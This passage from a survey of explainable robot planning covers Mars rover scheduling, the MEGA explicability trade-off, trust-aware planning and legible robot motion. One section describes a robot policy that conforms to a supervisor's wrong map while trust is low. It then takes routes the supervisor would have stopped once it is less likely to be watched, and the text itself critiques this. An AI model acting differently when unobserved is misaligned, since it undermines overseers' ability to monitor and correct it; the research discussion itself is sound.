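A tone shows that something needs attention, but a rover's team also wants to know why the rover acted as it did. Perseverance can choose its own path around rocks, so its team may learn the exact route only after the drive. To understand why it went left around a rock, the team may need the pictures it took on the way as well as a record of its position.

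Scheduling decisions are easier to reconstruct. On most earlier NASA rover missions, people scheduled each day's activities by hand and allowed plenty of time for them. Agrawal and colleagues report that activities on the Curiosity rover took 28% less time on average than predicted. In 2020 the Perseverance team planned to start with a scheduler on the ground and later use one on the rover, which could adjust the schedule as soon as an activity finished early or late. The team would then learn of some changes only after the rover had made them.

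The rover's computer is more than a thousand times slower than an ordinary 2016 desktop processor, and the scheduler can use only part of it. The scheduler therefore places activities one at a time in order of priority and never moves them afterward. The ground version runs on a faster computer but uses the same core algorithm so that the team can predict what the rover might do and later reconstruct what it did.

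This also saves bandwidth. If the team on the ground has a copy of the scheduler, the rover needs to send only the inputs the team couldn't have known, such as how long each activity actually took, instead of a full account of its reasoning. The team can rerun the scheduler to work out the rest.

A missing activity is harder to understand than a badly placed one, because the timetable contains nothing to inspect. Agrawal and colleagues' tool, Crosscheck, works out why the scheduler left an activity out. It first reruns the scheduler with only half of the higher-priority activities. If the missing activity now fits, the problem comes from the other half. Crosscheck keeps halving the range until it finds the earliest point at which the activity no longer fits. With 32 possible points, this takes five runs.

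The tool then looks for the smallest set of constraints that can't all hold at once. Suppose a half-hour activity has to happen between 12:00 and 14:00. It needs the rover's arm, which is free from 12:00 to 13:00 and from 15:00 to 17:00, and a camera that isn't ready until 13:00. Any two of these constraints leave room for the activity, but all three don't. Crosscheck tests single constraints, then pairs, then threes, so it would find this combination. The team can fix the problem by relaxing any one of the three.

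Like a minimally complete explanation, the result contains only what is needed to answer the question, so it may not include every obstacle. Once the team relaxes a constraint, a lower-priority activity that previously made no difference may get in the way, and the team has to run Crosscheck again.

### Should a robot with a poor link do what people expect?

Conforming needs no message, so the case for it is strongest when people can see the robot but can't receive explanations from it. A diver working beside an underwater vehicle may have no acoustic receiver, and a rescuer may meet a robot whose radio has failed. Unexpected movements can puzzle or endanger either of them.

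Conforming can also help people regain contact. A search party will look first along the robot's expected route. An orbiter can collect a rover's data only if the rover is awake when it passes overhead. The test on 24 March showed that a wrong expectation on the ground could spoil even a signal that had arrived safely. So even if a robot departs from its expected plan, it should probably keep to the agreed times, places and frequencies for communication.

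Those cases don't support the preprint's broader suggestion. A Mars team sees only what the rover sends. If the link can carry a photograph of a strange detour, it can also carry a sentence explaining it. If it can carry neither, nobody sees the detour at the time, so nobody is puzzled by it. The preprint's argument is somewhat stronger when the team receives only the rover's position, since a few coordinates may take no more data than a fact that explains the detour. Even then, the rover can save the explanation and send it with the coordinates.

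Detours can also use up a remote robot's scarcest resource. Perseverance's scheduler won't place an activity that would take the battery below its minimum charge, so a long detour can displace a scientific observation. In a collapsed building, the time spent on a detour might matter more than bandwidth. The plan the human expects may also be dangerous because, as Chakraborti and colleagues mention, the human may not know about some of the robot's safety constraints.

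In some places the robot can't conform at all. Every route it can take through the invented building needs at least one message to satisfy MEGA, so without a link no route satisfies it, whatever the value of α.

The human's expectations also go out of date while the robot is out of contact. Suppose that in each hour underground the robot finds one change that makes the expected route another two minutes slower than the best one. Conforming then adds two minutes to each trip after one hour, and sixteen after eight. The full explanation has also grown from one fact to eight, but if most of the effort lies in getting back into range, sending eight facts may take little more effort than sending one. The case for conforming therefore weakens the longer the robot is out of contact.

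Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that a robot that has just received a software update could reveal some of its new abilities and otherwise behave as before, so that its user adjusts gradually. This works when the robot is in regular contact with its user. During a long silence, the user can't learn about the new abilities, so the robot would give up efficiency for no benefit.

The case for conforming therefore depends on whether people need to understand the robot while it acts or only afterwards. Someone who understands it live can stop it, help it or move out of its way. A later reviewer can find faults, correct the mental model and change the robot's instructions for the next day, but can't undo the drive. Conforming mostly helps the live observer. If people will see only a record, a stored explanation can serve them just as well without a detour.

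### Getting by until the next contact

A team can explain some things before contact is lost. The commander and the robot's operator might agree that if the corridor is blocked, the robot may use any safe opening that saves at least three minutes over the stairwell. The commander would then expect the robot to take the gap if there is one, even without knowing that the wall has fallen. Agreeing in advance uses the link and the commander's attention while both are available. But people can plan only for the possibilities they have thought of. A general rule about priorities, like the one Perseverance's scheduler follows, is easier to remember than a separate instruction for each combination of conditions.

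If the robot can send even a few bits, a code can show which of the agreed cases has occurred. The designer also has to decide what silence means. DeCoste and colleagues describe a proposal under which the space telescope SIRTF would have sent a signal only when it needed help. Ground staff would have listened for the signal every two hours instead of waiting for contact every twelve. But if they heard nothing, they couldn't have known whether the telescope was fine or too badly damaged to transmit. Deep Space 1 reduced this problem by sending a "nominal" tone when all was well, though this left less power for its engine.

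The robot can store an explanation for anything the code doesn't cover. It should record what it knew when it made the decision, because later discoveries could make the choice look better or worse than it was. It should also record the expected route and its reason for rejecting that route. DeCoste and colleagues say that the missions then planned to Europa and Pluto would send back only about 5% of their engineering data, so they proposed keeping a selective archive on board. An archive is useless if the robot never makes contact again, so it makes sense to send the facts that would help people find or replace the robot before those that justify its route.

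When the decision is too risky to make alone, the robot can wait for a reply or put itself into a safe state. An underwater vehicle may be able to do both by rising to the surface, where its radio works. Deep Space 1's standby was a predefined configuration, so the team knew the spacecraft's state before it knew the cause. Stopping can still cause problems. Standby shut down the ion engine, and a rescue robot that stops in a narrow passage may block the only way out.

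## What unexplained behaviour costs

People who misread a robot's unexplained behaviour may interrupt a sound plan or make a bad plan of their own. The robot can avoid this by silently doing the extra work needed to match their expectations, but they then keep the false belief that made the work necessary. A designer can't set the inexplicability penalty sensibly without knowing what people do when a plan looks odd.

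### Stopping, watching and guessing

In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi and Sreedharan (2021) had 79 people supervise a simulated office robot for ten rounds. The participants had a faulty map that made the robot's best plan look impossible on three of the four tasks. A robot that reached its goal earned them 100 points, and one that failed lost them 200. Participants who were watching could stop the robot and take 50 points instead. The game assumed all the robot's plans would work, so stopping it earned them 50 points less than letting it finish and left the job undone.

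Watching has a cost even when the supervisor never intervenes. Participants who chose not to watch could label pictures for another 100 points, which they kept even if the robot failed. Suppose a supervisor can always recognise a plan that will fail, and let $p$ be the chance that the robot succeeds. Watching and labelling earn the same on average when

$$100p + 50(1-p) = 200p - 100(1-p), \quad \text{so} \quad p = 0.6.$$

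A participant who thought the robot had a more than 60% chance of succeeding should have left it alone. An unexplained route through an apparent wall could easily push that estimate below 60%, and the participant would then spend about three minutes watching the robot unnecessarily.

*Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2021) measured this extra watching. Sixty people played Snake, a computer game they couldn't pause, while a small robot crossed a large picture map beside them. They had to press a button if it entered certain squares, such as the comets on a space map. Half of them also heard that the robot was programmed to avoid those squares, and in the early trials they concentrated more on their game than the other half did. By the third trial the difference had gone, presumably because everyone had seen how the robot behaved.

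Each trial lasted about a minute, so people spent very little attention on the unexplained behaviour. But this robot did only one simple thing, and a robot that keeps finding new obstacles will keep surprising people. The result is also a slightly awkward argument for explaining, because the explanation encouraged people to rely on a robot that wrongly entered the forbidden squares in two of every three trials.

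People who guess may also guess wrong. Stange and Kopp, in *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation*, assume that users may take unexplained behaviour for an error or a deliberate refusal to cooperate. A rescue commander who thinks the robot has broken down may send a second one after it. One who thinks it has gone to photograph a different room may send the second robot to the original room, so that two robots do the same job. A robot that stops without explanation may also miss help it could have had. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, study explanations of failures partly because these explanations let people diagnose a problem and help the robot finish.

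### How much trust does it cost?

In one of the four groups in Zahedi and Sreedharan's study, the robot always took its best route and explained nothing. After the last round, participants in that group rated their trust at an average of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.74 in a group whose robot did what people expected until they trusted it. Trust in the first group had hardly changed since the first round, so the unexplained behaviour seems to have stopped trust from growing rather than lowered it.

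The researchers excluded anyone who had watched the robot in three rounds or fewer, because those people had seen too little of its behaviour. That removed between a quarter and a third of participants from the comparisons of how trust changed. Some of them may have stopped watching because they trusted the robot early, so the averages for the rest may not represent supervisors in general.

A sound detour can look like a mistake to someone with the wrong map, so research on robots' mistakes is also relevant. *A matter of consequences* describes a study in which 154 people followed an interactive story about a robot, and another in which six people met a physical robot repeatedly over three weeks. Errors damaged trust more when they came at the beginning and had severe consequences. Eder, Melhuish and Lemaignan found only a weak general effect of errors in two laboratory studies with 160 people.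 A robot's first few unexplained detours are therefore probably the most damaging, but it's hard to say how much damage they do. A detour that ends well should also do less harm than a real mistake.

Explaining afterwards can repair some of the damage, but more for some robots than others. In *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment* (2025), people watched videos of a robot failing at a task, and half saw a version in which it explained why. The explanation improved their opinion of Furhat, a robot head with a projected face, especially if they had expected little of it. It made hardly any difference for Pepper, a humanoid robot. *Effects of a Social Robot's Self-Explanations* (2020) found that explanations made a robot's behaviour seem more understandable and desirable, and that giving both the action and the reason for it helped more than giving either alone.

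### When people want an explanation

Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues (2024), in *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, showed 16 short videos of robots to 186 people and asked whether and how the robot should communicate afterwards. The videos covered seven kinds of situation: success, error, inability, uncertainty, a broken social norm, a suboptimal action and unforeseen circumstances. Participants could choose among responses such as apologising, asking for help and explaining why. Explaining why was one of the two highest-rated responses in every kind of situation except success, while the other responses suited far fewer situations.

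Two of the videos resemble the rescue robot's problem, one showing a suboptimal path and the other a path affected by unforeseen circumstances. To a commander with an old map, the two paths can look the same.

In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (Han and Yanco, 2020), 372 people watched a video of Baxter, a two-armed robot, failing to hand over a cup. The cup was slightly out of reach, but the viewers didn't know that. Six versions of the video varied what the robot did with its arm and whether it shook its head. People wanted an explanation in all six. When the robot shook its head without moving its arm, they wanted to know why it had disobeyed. They took the head shake for a refusal, which is the kind of misreading that Stange and Kopp are worried about.

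*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) reports that people wanted explanations from a robot doing daily kitchen cleaning more when its actions surprised them more. They preferred short explanations that stated the robot's intention and the relevant circumstances. A minimally complete explanation gives the circumstances but omits the intention if the person already knows the goal. This omission may leave too little information for someone who has begun to doubt that the robot is still pursuing that goal.

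People in video studies like these can ask for as many explanations as they want. They don't have to interrupt other work to listen, and nothing goes wrong if they misunderstand. Their answers are evidence of which behaviour puzzles people, but not of how much an explanation is worth to them.

### Paying to ask: the MEGA user study

Chakraborti and colleagues charged for explanations when they tested MEGA's three kinds of plan on 27 people. Each participant played the external commander in a mock search-and-rescue task and judged the robot's routes on 12 maps, knowing that their map might differ from the robot's. For each route, they had to decide whether it was the best available or merely one that worked, and they could ask for an explanation first.

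| What the participant did | Points |
|---|---|
| Judged the route correctly | +50 |
| Judged it incorrectly | −20 |
| Asked for an explanation | −5 |
| Skipped the map | 0 |
| Accepted a route that couldn't work | −400 |

None of the routes was impossible, but the participants didn't know that. Everyone received $10, plus a bonus of $3 to $10 for a score of at least 240.

On six of the maps, the robot followed its own best plan. On the other six, it could follow an explicable plan, which was the best route on the participant's map, or a balanced plan, which looked suboptimal on that map but needed a shorter explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues note in the earlier preprint that only three of the other six maps had both an explicable and a balanced plan.

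Participants asked for an explanation roughly 75 to 80% of the time when the plan looked suboptimal on their map. The rate was similar for the robot's best plans and for balanced plans, as the researchers had predicted, but fell to about a third for explicable plans. Balanced plans therefore saved effort only after people had asked, because the explanation contained one fact instead of two or three.

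Many people asked about plans that already looked right, which Chakraborti and colleagues attribute to the caution that the game encouraged and the difficulty of checking a route by eye. The scoring supports this explanation. A participant whose judgement had a probability $p$ of being correct could expect $70p - 20$ points without asking. If an explanation would settle the matter, asking first would yield 45 points, which was the better choice unless $p$ was above about 93%. The risk of losing 400 points made asking more attractive still. For someone otherwise sure of the answer, a 1.25% chance that the route was impossible was enough to justify giving up five points for an explanation.

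Participants also had good reason to ask because they knew their map might be wrong, so a route that looked best on it might not have been the best in the building. When the plan was explicable, however, the robot gave an empty explanation, as Chakraborti and colleagues describe in a fuller account of the study. Under model reconciliation, that answer is correct because the plan already made sense, but the participant had given up five points and still had the wrong map.

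The sample is small. The conference paper compares the three kinds of plan using the 54 responses to the two maps on which all three were possible. Only 13 of those responses concerned explicable plans and 12 concerned balanced ones. A third of 13 is about four requests, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 58%. That still suggests people ask less about explicable plans. But 12 responses are too few to show that balanced plans draw as many requests as the robot's best plans, because even a large difference could have gone unnoticed. The total number of responses is also puzzling. All the accounts give 382, which the conference paper describes as the number across all maps, but 27 people judging 12 maps would produce only 324.

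The large majority of people who asked for explanations then judged the route correctly. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the study, but there was no comparison group without explanations.

Participants also seemed to fall into two groups, one that mostly asked about odd-looking plans and one that took more chances. If real commanders divide in the same way, a value of α chosen for the average commander will suit neither group. With only 27 participants, though, the split could be due to chance. People may also ask often because they dislike risk, read maps badly or are curious, and only some of those reasons relate to the cost of an explanation.

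Wachowiak and colleagues found no significant link between people's preferred responses and personal factors such as their attitude to robots, so it may be hard to predict which group a new user will belong to. Learning from each user's own requests, as Chakraborti and colleagues propose, may be the only practical method.

### What silent conformity costs

Extra actions are the easier cost to count. In Zahedi and Sreedharan's study, the robot's best plan and the plan its supervisor expected had these costs on the robot's map.

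| Task | Best plan | Expected plan | Expected ÷ best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 17 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 19 | 500 | 26.3 |

The researchers invented these costs, including the rubble cost that accounts for the 500, so they don't show what is typical. They do show how much the cost of conforming can vary between tasks. On the supervisor's map, the expected plan for the fourth task costs only 13, and nothing about it suggests that the robot would do better to explain.

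Unexplained behaviour can also mislead an observer about what the robot can do, and the robot's log doesn't show this. A Martian who sees the rover empty its store before each new sample will go on believing that it has to. Suppose the Martian has time for twelve of the rover's actions before dark and expects each photograph to take six. The Martian will ask for two photographs. The rover will carry out the request perfectly, and the Martian will never find out that the rover could have taken twelve if it were already in position.

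Each time the agent acts in line with a person's false belief, it also makes that belief look better supported. An unexplained deviation at least gives the person a chance to learn. A commander who sees the robot come out on the far side of a supposedly solid wall can infer that the map is wrong.

MEGA scores one task at a time, so it leaves out the benefit of a corrected belief on later tasks. In the invented building with three routes, reporting one more fact saves four minutes, but the robot reports it only if α is above 0.25. If the robot will make the same trip ten times and the commander remembers the report, the same fact saves forty minutes and the threshold falls to 0.025. A planner that treats each trip separately could choose the stairwell all ten times.

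### Conforming first and deviating later

Zahedi and Sreedharan propose that a robot that works for the same supervisor every day should do what the supervisor expects while trust is low. Under their proposal, it can switch to its own best plans once the supervisor trusts it enough to stop watching.

They divide trust into several levels. At each level $i$, the supervisor watches with probability $\omega_i$, which falls as trust rises. If the robot's plan looks perfect to the supervisor, trust goes up one level. If the plan looks odd, the result depends on whether the supervisor was watching:

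- If nobody watched, trust still goes up a level, because the job got done.
- If the supervisor watched, trust may stay the same or fall a level, and a fall is more likely the odder the plan looks.

The expected cost of an odd-looking plan at level $i$ is

$$(1-\omega_i)\,C_{\text{unwatched}} + \omega_i\,C_{\text{watched}},$$

where the watched cost includes the work done before the supervisor stops the robot and a penalty for not finishing. The robot then looks for the policy with the lowest total cost over all future tasks, counting distant tasks less. From their participants' behaviour, Zahedi and Sreedharan estimated the chance of watching at 0.72, 0.64, 0.52 and 0.23 for four levels of trust.

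We can apply those rates to an invented example. A robot carries supplies through a building once a day. Its supervisor expects it to take a twelve-minute route, but the robot knows an eight-minute route that looks impossible on the supervisor's map. Whenever the supervisor sees the robot set off on the shorter route, they stop it, send it along the expected one and trust it one level less. The trip then takes fourteen minutes in total.

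| Trust level | Chance of watching | Average trip by the short route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 72% | 12.3 minutes |
| 2 | 64% | 11.8 minutes |
| 3 | 52% | 11.1 minutes |
| 4 (highest) | 23% | 9.4 minutes |

At the lowest level, for example, the average is 0.28 × 8 + 0.72 × 14 = 12.3 minutes. From level 2 upwards, the short route is on average quicker than the expected one that day, but taking it puts trust at risk. Four policies, each starting at the lowest level, give these average totals over ten days.

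| Policy | Total for ten days |
|---|---|
| Always take the expected route | 120 minutes |
| Always take the short route | 119 minutes |
| Take whichever is quicker on average that day | 114 minutes |
| Take the expected route until trust is highest, then the short one | 105 minutes |

The robot with the last policy loses about a minute over the second and third days by taking the expected route when the short one would have been slightly quicker. From the fourth day its trips average just under ten minutes. If the supervisor catches it on the short route, it goes back to the expected one until it has regained the trust it lost. The saving depends entirely on the supervisor watching less as trust grows. If supervisors watched half the time no matter how much they trusted the robot, conforming would bring no benefit.

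In Zahedi and Sreedharan's study, the trust-aware robot took the expected route at the two lower trust levels and its own best route at the two higher ones. Its average total cost, including the time people spent watching, was 156, compared with 3,170 for a robot that always conformed. Nearly all of that gap must come from the fourth task, because six rounds of it at 500 each already make 3,000. The game assigned tasks by trust level, so always conforming led the robot to the task where conforming cost the most. The standard deviation reported for the 3,170 is 4,045, which is more than ten rounds of such costs could produce. On a version of the rover problem, the same method had a less extreme effect, cutting the expected long-run cost from 416 to 179.

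Trust grew more slowly with the trust-aware robot than with the one that always conformed, but the difference wasn't statistically significant in a comparison of 28 people. Trust in the trust-aware robot ended at 0.74, compared with 0.55 for a robot that chose between the two plans at random.

### Trust without corrected beliefs

This policy is uncomfortable because the supervisor comes to trust the robot for doing what a wrong map predicts, and once the supervisor looks away, the robot does things they would have stopped. Sreedharan and colleagues warn in their textbook that machines able to model people's beliefs could also exploit their trust. A robot that behaves differently when someone is less likely to be watching is at least a mild example of this.

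One reply is that the trust is deserved, because the supervisor wants supplies delivered and the robot delivers them faster. Zahedi and Sreedharan assume that the robot's model is correct, so nothing goes wrong while nobody is watching. They acknowledge that this won't always hold, and suggest adding a large penalty for unobserved failure when the robot might be mistaken, so that it doesn't encourage more trust than it deserves. The penalty addresses errors in the robot's model, but the supervisor still relies on the wrong map.

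Zahedi and Sreedharan's framework also lets the robot earn trust by explaining, so it could take the short route from the first day and give the reason. In the example, the ten-day total would then be 80 minutes plus the time spent explaining. If the supervisor remembers the explanation, explaining beats the trust-building policy as long as it takes less than about 25 minutes. If the building changes every day and the robot has to explain again each day, each explanation has to take less than about two and a half minutes.

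The study didn't test this option, because its robots either conformed or deviated without explaining. The theory also assumes that no information carries over from one task to the next, so it gives a corrected belief no value on later tasks. That assumption favours silent conformity. It is reasonable for a robot that works in a different building every day, but much less so for one that uses the same corridors all year.

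Zahedi and Sreedharan leave open whether supervisors care if a plan matched their expectations from the start or made sense only after an explanation. If an explained plan earns less trust than an expected one, a robot may still have reason to conform to expectations for the first few days, even when explaining is easy.

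## Actions that inform without words

A supervisor who thinks that a robot can lift only ten kilos will probably change their mind after watching it carry a twenty-kilo crate. The robot had to move the crate anyway, so the correction took no extra work and nobody had to read a message. The supervisor's change of mind is an epistemic side effect, as when the rescue commander saw the opened door and learned that it had been unlocked. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that people do the same when they demonstrate a skill instead of describing it first.

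Lifting the crate informs the supervisor only if they are watching and conclude that the robot is stronger than they thought. If they decide instead that the crate must be empty, they still underestimate the robot, are now wrong about the crate too, and may hurt their back lifting the next one.

A planner has to predict all of this. In Sreedharan and colleagues' method, the robot doesn't explain effects the person can observe, and the planner assumes it knows which effects those are. Further inferences, such as how much the robot can lift, come from an expert or from rules of thumb. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest restricting such rules to facts the plan hasn't used before, so that the planner doesn't depend on the observer to reason back through all the robot's earlier actions. If the prediction is wrong, the planner's copy of the mental model contains a correction the person never made,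 and later plans will rely on it. The planner may not find out, because people don't usually acknowledge a gesture as they might a spoken message.

### Inferring a goal from part of a path

Much of the research on informative actions studies the path of a robot's hand across a table. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) separated two properties that earlier researchers had tended to treat as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. A predictable reach is an explicable plan on a small scale, whereas a legible reach may look slightly odd because it is shaped to reveal its goal.

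Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the mathematics in full. They assume that the observer expects the robot to be efficient and asks, for each possible goal, how sensible the movement so far would be as the start of a trip there. If the hand has moved from $S$ to $Q$, the probability of goal $G$ is

$$P(G \mid S \to Q) \propto \frac{\exp\left(-C(S \to Q) - V_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-V_G(S)\right)}\,P(G).$$

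$C(S \to Q)$ is the cost of the path so far, $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest possible cost of getting from $Q$ to $G$, and $P(G)$ is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The fraction compares the lowest-cost path to $G$ that includes the observed movement with the lowest-cost path from $S$ to $G$ overall. Each unit of extra cost in the first path divides the goal's likelihood by about 2.7.

The legibility score is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal $G^*$ during the movement:

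$$\text{legibility} = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid S \to \xi(t))\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}.$$

Here $\xi(t)$ is the position of the hand at time $t$. The weight $f(t)$ can be the time remaining, so that early clues count most, because by the end of the reach everyone can see which object the robot has picked up.

### Two cups, ten centimetres apart

Suppose two cups stand 40 cm in front of the robot's hand, one 5 cm left of centre and the other 5 cm right. The robot is reaching for the right-hand cup, but at first both cups seem equally likely to be its target. Each centimetre of travel carries a penalty of one unit.

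On the straight path, after 10 cm of forward movement, the hand is 30.23 cm from the right cup and 30.64 cm from the left. The path so far has the same cost for either goal, and both cups were equally far from the start, so those terms cancel. The probability of the right cup is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(30.64 - 30.23)}} \approx 0.60.$$

Now let the hand bend outward instead, passing 6, 8 and 7 cm to the right of centre on its way.

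| Forward movement | Straight path | Bent path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 50% | 50% |
| 10 cm | 60% | 87% |
| 20 cm | 77% | 97% |
| 30 cm | 96% | 99.6% |
| Path length | 40.3 cm | 42.1 cm |

Weighting the first four rows 4, 3, 2 and 1 gives legibility scores of about 0.63 for the straight reach and 0.76 for the bent one. An observer who needs to be 85% sure before starting their own part of the job could start a quarter of the way through the bent reach, but only about 60% of the way through the straight one.

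The shortest path to the target cup is also a fairly efficient start towards the left cup. The legible path bends away from the left cup so that it is a poor start towards it, which in this case adds less than two centimetres to the robot's movement.

The percentages depend heavily on the unit, as the exponential inexplicability penalty did. If each metre had a cost of one unit, then under the model the observer would be only 52% sure of the goal when the hand touched the cup. A designer has to fit the scale to how real people judge movement. Length is the simplest choice of cost, but Dragan and Srinivasa's planner adds up squared velocities, which also makes a straight line the most efficient path.

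### What observers made of it

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a reach for one of two nearby objects. The reacher was a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human whose head was cropped out to hide their gaze. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and earlier correct answers earned higher scores. Their scores averaged 6.75 for legible paths and 5.73 for predictable ones, while random guessing would have earned 2.5. The difference was statistically significant, but the type of path explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

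Other participants imagined the movement first and then rated how well the video matched it. For the dot, they had expected the straight path. For HERB they hadn't, and the legible path matched their expectations at least as well. (Dragan and Srinivasa say that the human's straight reach was also the more predictable one, but they print a p-value of 0.28 for it, which is either a misprint or no evidence at all.)

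Five more people then described how they expected HERB to move, and gave five different reasons. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would push against the other object for support. The planner had computed its paths from a single idea of efficiency that none of them shared, so it was wrong about how they expected the robot to move.

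A robot can also bend its path too far. With two goals and the squared-velocity cost, a wider bend always improves the score, so a planner with no limit would keep moving the hand further out. Dragan and Srinivasa prevent this by setting a maximum path cost $\beta$. They tested seven limits, from one that allowed only the straight path up to 320, using data from 297 people. Legibility rose until $\beta$ reached 40 and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. Those who saw the widest bend were less confident about the goal than those who saw the path for $\beta = 40$, and more inclined to think that the robot was heading for neither object. The formula can't represent this false inference because its list of goals contains only the two objects.

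The layout of objects also limits how legible a movement can be. If the target stands between two other objects, bending the path either way suggests one of those instead, so the straight path is already the most legible. Near an obstacle, a legible path may pass closer to it than people expect, which seems unwise when a collision would be serious.

### Legible motion in joint work

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether legible motion helps people get a job done, which watching a video can't show. In the study, 18 people filled tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. Every participant worked with predictable motion, legible motion and motion from an ordinary planner that only avoids collisions.

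When the cups were close together, people identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. When the cups were far apart, legible motion made no difference. The total time people took to deliver the ingredients fell for 15 of them, but the average reduction wasn't statistically significant. Videos showed that some guessed correctly and then hesitated, looking back at the robot to check. The robot also took longer to do its part than the people took to do theirs, so they couldn't have finished an order much sooner by starting earlier. The researchers gave every movement the same duration, so the longer path took the robot no extra time.

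Twelve participants preferred the legible motion. They also tended to rate it as more predictable, and even to call it direct, though it was neither the most efficient path nor the one people expect in advance. When 16 people watched similar movements online without a task to do, they chose the predictable path as the better match for their expectations about 70% of the time. People who find a movement useful seem to come to think they had expected it. If so, the oddness of a legible path may matter less than a planner would estimate from the person's expectations beforehand.

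The collision-avoiding planner did worst on nearly every measure, though the researchers had deliberately picked its least legible paths. Some participants thought the robot was searching for a cup or trying to trick them, even though its movements weren't meant to communicate anything.

### Trying and failing on purpose

The same approach can show that a robot is unable to do something. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, considered tasks where the robot's hand can move only so far, such as lifting a cup that is too heavy. A robot that stops at that point looks much like one that has crashed. Their robot instead makes a visible attempt, raising its elbow while its hand stays on the cup, as if it were straining to lift.

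The planner finds this movement by making other parts of the robot copy what the hand would have done. Let $u$ be the movement the hand should have made, $v_b$ the movement of body part $b$, and $\theta_b$ the angle between them. With the hand fixed in place, the planner tries to make

$$\sum_b \lVert v_b \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert \, (\cos\theta_b)^k$$

large while keeping the motion smooth and free of collisions. A larger $k$ puts more weight on direction and less on size. With the value Kwon and colleagues chose, $k = 3$, an elbow that moves 10 cm in exactly the right direction counts for 10, and one that moves 10 cm at 30 degrees to it counts for about 6.5.

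More obvious methods failed because the attempt that most resembles the real action isn't the one that looks right to an observer. Copying the joint angles of a successful lift made the elbow go down, because the arm would have bent that way if the lift had worked. Moving each body part as it would have moved in a successful push made the robot swing sideways.

In two preliminary studies of 60 people each, participants preferred a quick attempt followed by a slower return and found three attempts clearer than one. The main study had 120 people and five tasks: lifting the heavy cup, opening a locked cabinet, turning a locked door handle, and pushing an immovable shelf forwards or sideways. Each participant first saw either the new motion or an older method, in which the robot repeatedly backs away from the point of failure and returns to it.

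| | Repeated failure | Attempted motion |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the correct goal first, of four | 60% | 95% |
| Average rank of the correct goal | 1.65 | 1.05 |
| Average rank of the correct cause, of five | 3.02 | 1.98 |

The attempts also made people more willing to help the robot and to work with it again. Recognition of the goal improved most in the two pushing tasks. A hand on a cup already suggests lifting, but a hand resting against a shelf could mean many things.

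The result for causes is harder to interpret because the list people ranked had two correct answers. Besides the true cause, such as the cup being too heavy, Kwon and colleagues accepted "not strong enough", since their method can't tell the two apart. If everyone had ranked these two answers first and second, with half choosing each order, the true cause would have had an average rank of 1.5. The actual average was 1.98, so either nearly everyone put "not strong enough" first or some people ranked a wrong cause above the true one. The attempt did make people less inclined to blame a crash, a missing skill or a robot waiting for permission, but it didn't show whether they should fetch a lighter cup or a stronger robot.

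### Why goals are easier to show than causes

An action helps an observer decide between possibilities only if they would have produced different actions. When two cups are in plain view, the observer knows the possible goals, and reaching for the left cup soon looks different from reaching for the right one. But the elbow strains the same way whether the cup is too heavy or the arm is too weak. In the formula for legible motion, the strain would be equally likely under both explanations, so watching longer would not change the odds between them.

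The cause of an action is often hidden as well. When the robot goes through the gap in the invented building, the commander can see that there is a gap but not that rubble blocks the corridor. The robot can use words to describe places it avoids, plans it has rejected and limits it hasn't yet reached.

Extra gestures don't necessarily help, as Baxter's misread head shake showed.

### Gesture or sentence?

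A gesture takes some of the robot's time whenever the robot repeats it, while a sentence may need the listener's attention only once if they remember it. Which takes less time and attention overall therefore depends a great deal on how long the information stays useful.

A robot's goal may last only a few seconds, and its next reach may be for a different cup, so it would have to speak again. If its hand moves at 30 cm per second, bending the path to show which of the two cups it is reaching for adds 0.06 seconds, whereas hearing "right-hand cup" takes about a second. Over a hundred reaches, the bent paths take six seconds of the robot's time, and the sentences take a hundred seconds of the listener's. Speaking would be better only if a second of the robot's time were worth more than about 17 seconds of the listener's.

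A limit on what the robot can lift may last for years. Suppose the robot shows that a cup is too heavy by trying to lift it three times, which takes 10 seconds, while hearing "I can't lift more than two kilos" and getting back to work takes 23. If a second spent on either counts equally, the gesture is better for one or two failures and the sentence is better from the third onward. More generally, if a gesture takes $g$ seconds and a sentence takes $s$, the sentence is better when it replaces more than $s/g$ gestures before the person forgets it. People can also learn from the first failed attempt, but only about that cup, whereas the sentence covers every object in the room.

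Gestures take attention too, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the rescue commander can watch the robot's camera. The gap will come into view when the robot reaches it, and a one-minute detour past the corridor would show the rubble. At MEGA's exchange rate, the detour is preferable to a message about the rubble whenever α is below 1. But the commander might have to watch nine minutes of video to learn what a five-second message could have conveyed, so showing makes sense if they are watching anyway.

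A screen avoids some of these problems, because it can show the goal directly and people can look when they like. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024) studied an assistive robot arm that infers which object its user is steering towards. In half the trials a display showed the probability the robot assigned to each object, and in the other half people had to judge from its movement. Both the 25 online participants and the 10 who steered a real arm gave less input when they had the display. They could see that the robot had identified their goal, so they let it carry on. The robot wasn't using legible motion, though, so the study doesn't show whether a display works better than motion chosen to reveal the goal.

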